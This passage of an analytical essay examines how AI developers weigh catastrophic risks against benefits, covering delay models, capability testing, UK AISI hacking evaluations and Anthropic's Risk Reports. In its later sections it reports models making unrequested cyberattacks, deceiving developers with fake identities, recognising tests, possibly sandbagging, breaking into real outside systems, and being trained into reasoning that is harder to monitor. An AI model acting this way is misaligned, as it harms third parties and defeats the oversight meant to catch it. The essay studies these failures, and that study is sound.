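The break-even figures treat the risk as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

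The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

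Since nobody knows the true values, he ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the best level of spending in the main example from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

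The exact percentages mean little because they rest on guesses about what money can buy. But avoiding even a 1% risk of catastrophe is highly valuable regardless of those guesses, so a company that can remove part of such a risk at a reasonable price should do so before releasing the model.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the medical case much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, while about 170,000 people die every day without it. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison people often make.

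He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

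These limits sound shocking because the only alternative in the comparison is to give up superintelligence forever. A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also costs about two percentage points. Gain and loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many such combinations, including these:

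| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the risk barely falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. Giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the delay. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years.

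Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system becomes available, because researchers can then test the system itself. He advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

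A company can use this argument to justify an ordinary release only to the extent that the release brings such cures closer. If holding back one model for three months delayed the end of ageing and disease by a day, 170,000 more people might die. If it did not delay those cures at all, only the model's ordinary benefits would be lost. The company would have to say which outcome it expects and why, and explain why restricted access for medical researchers could not deliver most of the same benefit. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

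Leaving out future generations is the most important assumption. Bostrom earlier estimated that 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, could still live on Earth. At today's death rate, about 6 billion people would die during a century of delay. If all those future people counted equally, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 1.6 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that that reasoning would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, which fits Jones's result.

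A middle position counts not only people's own remaining years but also the wish many have for their children to outlive them and their society to carry on. Bostrom replies that concern for the young may roughly cancel out against concern for parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. That is a fair answer about relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, and people's interests differ. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, a person with 5 years left would gain from a launch with any risk of death below 80%. For a child with 75 years left, the limit would be 21%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to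 lose. But many children would then face a risk that is bad for them, for the benefit of other people.

### Häggström on gambling with other people's lives

Häggström applies the question of consent to one executive's decision about one release. He imagines a taxi that has to stop for a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

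Häggström acknowledges that the cases differ in several ways. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model. A model used by millions of people does far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also endanger eight billion lives rather than four. And the driver at least asks the passengers. Häggström thinks these differences together give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, instead of leaving others to show that it is large.

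He wants democratic consent, with AI risk at the centre of election campaigns and voters who understand it. He doesn't demand that every person on Earth agree, because one refusal could then stop any large project.

The comparison is persuasive mainly because five minutes are worth so little. Suppose the vehicle is an ambulance whose patient will die unless it crosses the bridge now. Jumping has a 1% chance of killing four people, or 0.04 expected deaths, while waiting means one certain death. Most people would probably want the driver to jump. Defenders of faster progress similarly reply that refusing a risk can also lead to deaths, and that the people who die waiting for a cure did not consent either.

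How well that reply works depends on what the release would do. A model that mostly helps people write software is closer to the taxi than to the ambulance. To offset the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would have to save more than 8,000 lives that a later or more restricted release could not save.

The reply also equates causing a death with failing to prevent one, which most moral and legal traditions do not. A company that releases a dangerous model creates a new threat to people who have nothing to do with it, while a company that waits leaves them exposed to diseases it did not cause. A company also doesn't normally need permission to keep a product off the market. This is a good reason to give extra weight to deaths the company causes, as ALARP does in a limited way, but not to ignore deaths the company fails to prevent. If a delay would clearly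 lead to a hundred thousand more deaths and barely reduce the risk of catastrophe, the distinction between causing and allowing deaths would not be a good reason to delay.

### Facts and values

Bostrom and Häggström might give the same advice in some cases. Häggström believes that AI development carries a double-digit percentage risk of extinction. If that risk is 20% and safety work can halve it every year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is 2.6 years, even though Bostrom counts only people now alive. If safety work removes just 1% of the risk each year, the model's best choice is to launch immediately. Häggström would not accept that, and a better estimate of the risk would not change his mind.

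In the first case, any remaining dispute is mostly about facts: how large the risk is, how quickly waiting reduces it, how much sooner a release would bring new cures, and whether safer tools could bring them just as soon. Tests, forecasts and experience can narrow these disagreements, though perhaps not before a company has to decide.

In the second case, the dispute is about values. People disagree about whether those who don't yet exist should count, whether causing deaths is worse than allowing them, whether a company may decide for everyone else, and whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on risk.

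Choosing γ is partly an empirical question and partly a moral one. Economists can estimate it from how people trade money against danger. But people make those trades for themselves, and the trades rarely involve a chance of killing everyone. Using the same number to decide what risk a company may impose on the whole world is a moral choice, and in Jones's model that choice can move the limit on acceptable risk from 35% to 1.9%.

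## Why is the analysis easier when a system cannot cause serious harm?

Bostrom, Häggström and Jones disagree about what to do when there is a chance of catastrophe. If a model has no chance of causing one, a company can release it without settling their disagreement. AI companies were in that position for years, and they justified their releases with the *inability argument*: the model is safe to release because it is not capable of causing or enabling severe harm.

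### The argument step by step

A full version of the argument goes like this:

1. Name a severe harm, such as an epidemic that a small group starts on purpose.
2. Work out which abilities a model would need to cause that harm, or to give someone substantial help with it.
3. Test the model for those abilities, and try hard to bring them out.
4. Leave a margin for improvements that people could make after the release.
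5. If the model still falls clearly short, conclude that it adds almost nothing to the chance of that harm, and treat the severe-harm term as zero.

The company then has to repeat all this for every other severe harm it can think of.

The analysis is easier because most severe harms require several abilities at once, so it is enough to show that attackers using the model would still lack one of them. For example, if attackers cannot make a pathogen by themselves and the model cannot help them make one, it hardly matters how well the model plans the rest of the attack. But this reasoning fails if the attackers can get the missing ability somewhere else, such as from a skilled accomplice or other software.

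Testing is the difficult part, because success and failure are not equally informative. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. A model that fails may be incapable, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Let d be the chance that a test reveals an ability the model really has, and assume that a model without the ability always fails. Then

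P(able | failed) = P(able) × (1 − d) / [P(able) × (1 − d) + P(not able)]

Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If a thorough test (d = 95%) doesn't find the ability, the chance falls to 1.2%. If a hasty test (d = 60%) doesn't find it, the chance is still 9.1%. Suppose also that releasing a model with this ability has a 5% chance of causing severe harm, which counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is then 0.6 units after the thorough test and 4.5 after the hasty one, even though neither test found the ability.

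The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with only a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The margin is there because models improve after release, as users find better prompts and connect them to new software. Companies can allow for this by testing for something easier than the harm itself. For example, a model that can't find its way through a small, badly defended network is probably a long way from breaking into a well-defended one. The margin has to last until the next assessment if the model stays on the company's computers, but with open weights it has to cover everything anyone will ever do to the model.

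### What the company no longer has to settle

When the chance of catastrophe is zero, the three decision rules from the previous section no longer conflict. In the example with three levels of safeguards, basic safeguards give the most benefit, 100 units. They therefore maximise expected value, and they are allowed under any ceiling on catastrophe risk. They also satisfy ALARP, since stricter safeguards would reduce the benefit by at least 30 units without reducing expected loss. The company doesn't need a value for γ or a view about future generations. It is also easier to compare ways of releasing a model. Without the severe-harm term, general release of the hypothetical security model is worth 8 units, compared with 3.9 for restricted access.

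Safeguards also matter much less when a system cannot cause serious harm, as Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic no longer relied on its models being unable to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its protections against that risk included filters that screen conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, manual vetting of users who want an exemption from the filters, and controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, unable to help anyone develop novel weapons, and the only measure the summary lists for that risk is continued monitoring of what its models can do.

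A model's motives also matter less when it can't cause serious harm. Anthropic considers serious damage from sabotage by its own models very unlikely if they can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely review their work. If models routinely did the work of senior engineers with little oversight, Anthropic would consider serious damage highly plausible, and the likelihood would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

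By September 2026, models' motives had become a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises with its filters off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model made attacks nobody had asked for, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It also created fake identities to deceive software developers. In a model that was bad at hacking, the same behaviour would be a defect to fix in the next version.

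The company can also recover from its mistakes. If fraud costs twice as much as the company forecast, it can tighten its filters and do better the next quarter. Manufacturers improve most new products this way. When severe harm is possible, the first mistake may kill thousands of people, so learning by trial and error is no longer reasonable.

This reasoning depends on "almost nothing" being close enough to zero. A one-in-a-million chance is small enough to ignore for an attack that might kill thousands, but it isn't obviously small enough for human extinction, as Häggström's example with the same odds suggests. Testing alone can't establish odds that low, because it would take about three million independent failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in a million. The company would also need to understand why the model can't cause the harm.

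### Harms that the argument leaves out

A model that can't cause a catastrophe can still do a lot of damage in small amounts. If each user causes an average of one dollar of fraud a year, a thousand users cause $1,000 of losses and a billion users cause $1 billion. Even $1 billion is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and capability tests would not detect the difference because the model is equally capable in both cases. Anthropic deliberately limits its report to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its usage policy and separate research, so a "very low" risk rating in that report does not cover fraud.

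The argument can also leave out what happens when people combine a model with other tools. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers connected software built for legitimate security testing to cheap open models or to illegally resold access. The agency noted that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. The attacks did change in cost, speed and persistence.

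A test for whether a model enables new kinds of attack would miss the harm from making existing attacks easier. If an intrusion used to take a skilled person a week and now costs a few dollars, there will be more intrusions. Ordinary harms can also add up to a severe one, since 30,000 attacks that each cost $10 million would cost $300 billion in total. A company could reasonably reply that no single release is responsible for that total, but it should still count its release's share as an ordinary harm.

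### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic stopped relying on the inability argument for biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections that it had not used for any earlier model. Anthropic had ruled out this danger for every previous model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous in this way.

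The company should have to show that the ability is missing, so an unclear result should count against the company. Anthropic continued to make this argument for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. It released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the lighter ASL-2 protections and still used them for Sonnet 4 in February 2026, on the grounds that the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry was noticeably weaker.

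Opus 4 may never have needed the extra protections. In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with AI models of about the same age did no better than novices with only the internet. But Anthropic had to decide before those results existed. If the protections were unnecessary, they required some extra engineering and inconvenienced biologists whose legitimate questions the filters blocked. Leaving out protections that were needed could have done far more harm.

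### METR's review, May 2026

The other case is AI that could do research and development without people. It might speed up whole fields of technology, and Anthropic worries that this could upset the balance of power between nations or, if the AI had dangerous goals of its own, lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's February report put the risk at "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully.

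That is a plain inability argument, but the third step had become a problem. Tests *saturate* when models score so well that the results no longer distinguish a model that has the dangerous ability from one that doesn't. Anthropic's research tests were saturating, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about what the model could do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and judged the support inadequate. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and one answer is about 6% of a sample of 16.

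Another objection to the second step would apply however many people Anthropic had surveyed. Anthropic asked whether the model could automate research completely, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it reached that point, and that this could also contribute to the danger. A model could therefore fail Anthropic's test and still be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because no one had publicly reported, in the months since the release, that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The absence of such reports is good evidence, but no company can have it when it decides whether to release a model. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate research, people would also have learned that from reports after the release.

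Anthropic seems to have responded by revising the report. METR published a second review alongside the first, covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. By its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons.

### Astra on the hardest test network

The argument failed more quickly for hacking. AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks that a model must work through without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

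AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a way in. The results, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, were as follows:

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
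|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer can do. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. But the models had no internet access, and a small network offers fewer ways in, which made the task harder.

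These caveats would matter a great deal if AISI were trying to predict how often real attacks will succeed, but they matter much less to a company that wants to argue inability. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A determined attacker might get a foothold by other means, and plenty of organisations don't monitor their networks overnight. The missing defenders are the most serious gap, because the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. But the company has to show that the models would fail to avoid it, and this test provides no evidence of that.

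OpenAI had already stopped arguing that its models could not cause serious harm. Its "critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model reached this level. By the time it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI had concluded that the newer model did reach it, and AISI's results support that rating.

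A model that fails a test can soon be followed by one that passes it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and its successor, which solved the same network every time, appeared in September. AISI also thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, so its failures under the tested conditions don't show that it could never solve the network.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard", up from 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved any rated "elite". This would support the argument that the models can't cause severe harm only if such harm required elite skill. It probably doesn't, because the most damaging attacks don't always strike the best-defended targets.

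OpenAI's case for release now depends on safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in its own jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. It also reports stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. The higher refusal rate is a large improvement, but it is less reassuring than a model that can't help. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying. Analysts then have to estimate how well that monitoring works, which they didn't have to do when the model was unable to help.

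### When the model suspects a test

A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. AISI published this figure in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The number doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where signs inside the model link its awareness of a test to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share by this measure was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.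 Without that information, readers can't correct for the effect.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, explains that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test might look harmless during evaluation and then act differently once people are using it. This mostly undermines tests of how a model behaves. It doesn't weaken the Zero Energy results, since a model can't fake breaking into a network. But a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a capable model in the earlier example had a 10% chance of doing this, the thorough test would detect the ability 85.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the chance that a model that fails the test has the ability anyway would rise from 1.2% to 3.5%.

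Companies can reply that today's models aren't good enough at deception to get away with this. In the part of its August report on misaligned models, Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. This is another inability argument, and a harder one to support, because a model with that ability could pass the tests meant to detect it. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than it believes.

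One remedy is to examine the model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the access this requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. That is sensible for models on a company's own computers, but it can't work for open weights, because the tests before release are the last chance to decide whether to release them.

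### Where the argument still holds

The argument still holds for narrow systems, such as a program that transcribes speech. It also holds for many small or old language models, and for most of the severe harms in this section, if someone has tested the models with the tools people will attach to them.

For the strongest models at the end of 2026, whether a developer can still argue that its model cannot cause serious harm depends on the harm. For cyberattacks, the argument has failed, at least for OpenAI's Astra models. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, but a rival with a similarly strong model can't assume that its model would fail the test. For biological weapons of known kinds, Anthropic gave up the argument in 2025 without proof that its models were dangerous, and models have become much stronger since then.

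The risks from novel biological weapons and fully automated research are less clear. In February Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but rejected its evidence. Both judgements concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and may still be right about that model, but they don't cover Mythos 5.2. A company that wants to make the same argument for a newer model has to support it with tests that haven't saturated.

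The inability argument is hardest to apply to open-weight models. It covers more of them today because they are weaker than the best closed models. In 2025 AISI found that they trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in hacking. It has since measured a smaller gap, though it warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps so quickly. If they trailed GPT-6 Astra by 6 to 10 months, anyone could download a model of that strength between March and July 2027. Its developer would have to drop the inability argument for hacking, as OpenAI did, but could not rely on refusals and account limits instead, because users could remove them.

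## How have AI companies weighed risks against benefits in practice?

When a company can no longer show that its model is incapable of severe harm, it has to explain why releasing the model is worth the risk. Anthropic has promised to publish its explanation in a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI and Meta use different rules. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

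Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the requirements. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

A report starts with threat models, the specific ways in which an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic must explain how it chose them and cover at least four: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. For each threat model, it then presents the evidence about abilities and behaviour, and describes the safeguards and how well they work. Next, it assesses the risk that remains from each threat with those safeguards in place, and the overall risk. The report ends with the risk-benefit determination.

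The policy covers that last step in one sentence, which requires Anthropic to state its conclusion and the reasons for it. The policy doesn't specify how to compare benefits with risks or how far the benefits must outweigh the risks, and it doesn't require Anthropic to consider other ways of releasing the model.

The approved report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusion. Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable for transparency but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

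### Four ratings without numbers

Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. It rated the four threats as follows:

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

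When Anthropic introduced the reports, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but ratings such as "very low" and "low" don't quantify risk. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that no strict definition seems to separate these two ratings, which leaves the conclusions somewhat impressionistic. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the February report that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally about which threats are worst.

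The missing probability matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because many people would describe both a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-million yearly chance as very low. For a pandemic that kills 30 million people, a one-in-a-thousand chance means 30,000 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-a-million chance means 30. A modest benefit could justify 30 expected deaths a year but not 30,000.

### The benefits claimed in February

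The February report has more than 70 pages on the four threats, about four on benefits and two sentences on the determination. Anthropic claims three kinds of benefit from being at the frontier. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as life sciences. It can develop safety practices, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and pass them on to other developers. It can also inform governments and the public about what AI can do, more credibly than it otherwise could.

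Anthropic's examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used its connections to scientific literature and similar tools in the previous 28 days. It had also published its methods for resisting jailbreaks and supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. But it did not estimate the value of any of these, and the number of users doesn't show how much faster the scientists worked or what they discovered.

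Anthropic deliberately counted only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides. This standard is strict because it excludes most of what ordinary customers gain, since a programmer who couldn't use Claude would probably use a rival's model. The report discusses risks both as an addition to other developers' risks and as the total if every developer behaved like Anthropic. The determination doesn't specify which of these it weighs against the benefits. The choice matters because subtracting an industry-wide risk from one company's additional benefit would make little sense.

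Anthropic briefly argues that continued development and deployment pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do good. This is reasonable if the risks really are low, because even modest benefits would outweigh them. Anthropic acknowledges that the benefits will need closer attention if the risks rise.

The weakness in this argument is that the benefits come from the company's position at the frontier, not from any particular model. Suppose Anthropic had offered Claude Opus 4.6 only to vetted customers for its first three months. It might have lost its place at the frontier, or it might have lost some revenue and kept nearly all the listed benefits. The report doesn't examine which would have happened. Without that analysis, staying at the frontier is an equally good argument for every release, including one that does more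 harm than good.

Anthropic also says its models may speed up AI development elsewhere, for example when other developers train their own models on Claude's answers. It leaves such downsides out of the ratings, but calls them hard to quantify and treats them as a caveat to its conclusion.

### The August calculations

The August report had much more to cover because, since February, Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and had generally released a version called Fable 5. The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, so its determination on Fable 5 appeared about two months after the model did. The reports show how the company reasons, but this determination came too late to inform the release.

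Some of the evidence had improved. In February, Anthropic based its rating for automated research mainly on the staff survey that METR criticised. In August, it added a test built from technical problems its staff had solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview handled reliably. thezvi reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, which gives readers a more specific claim to dispute than a rating of "low".

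For misalignment, Anthropic wrote the risk as a formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that it divides misalignment into three kinds and multiplies three quantities for each:

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Here p is the chance that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then rates most of the terms in words:

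| Kind of misalignment | Chance (p) | Harm (h) | Share not prevented (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in certain situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

The formula helps critics see which claim to attack, but it can't produce a number when its terms are rated only "low" or "somewhat low". One mistaken belief can also make both terms too low. Anthropic has seen no serious sabotage, and it treats this as evidence that there has been none, because it believes its models are bad at undermining oversight unnoticed. Suppose it estimates p and u at 2% each, for a product of 0.04%. If the models are better at hiding than it believes and both terms are really 20%, the product is 4%, a hundred times as large.

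thezvi lists the probabilities given with the novel-weapons rating: a 1–10% chance that any given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce.

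Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. Its "low" rating for this risk covers a range of yearly probabilities. At the top of that range, about 0.2%, the expected damage would be at least twice that of the COVID-19 example. At the bottom, it would be about 1/200 of the example's.

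Only the danger that Claude adds should count against releasing it. But even 1% of the top figure would be several billion dollars a year, and Anthropic would need to show benefits on that scale. thezvi also doubts that the top figure is high enough. He thinks large states would be more likely to try than Anthropic assumes, and notes that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

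The August list of benefits is longer and includes giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview, refusing to let customers use Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, publishing the company's own failures, supporting state safety laws, and researching models' character and welfare. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks. thezvi sees some merit in several of the claims but says the company obviously can't be objective about them. He and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) note that the Trust had not asked for an outside review.

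Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal documents and messages. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the misalignment section largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. That openness is commendable, but a review by one of the models under assessment can't replace an independent one.

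### Eleven months without filters

The August report also described a lapse that bears on how far outsiders can trust estimates of residual risk. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

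Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors did not run checks that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 chosen at random from the tests. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

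That is probably right about the harm, but it is less reassuring about the estimate, because Anthropic did not consider these platforms when it rated the risk in February. It has since changed that rating from "very low" to "low". Better measurements of the filters would not have revealed the error, because it was in the list of ways that harm could happen.

Mistakenly leaving a channel unfiltered matters more when the filters are good. Suppose filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, but 2% of such requests arrive through a channel that has no filters. About 3% then get through, three times what a company would expect from testing the filters alone. With filters that stop only 90%, the same gap would raise the share from 10% to about 12%. These figures assume that attackers don't know about the gap, since an attacker who did would send every request through it.

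Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that it now considers other, undiscovered problems of this kind more likely. It had already found another one. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic (2026) found a fourth case among them. This case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the February report. Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it rated the risk of sabotage as very low.

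The August report also revealed errors in how Anthropic trained its models. The models' written reasoning had sometimes influenced their rewards, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but rewarding it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. thezvi reports that Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

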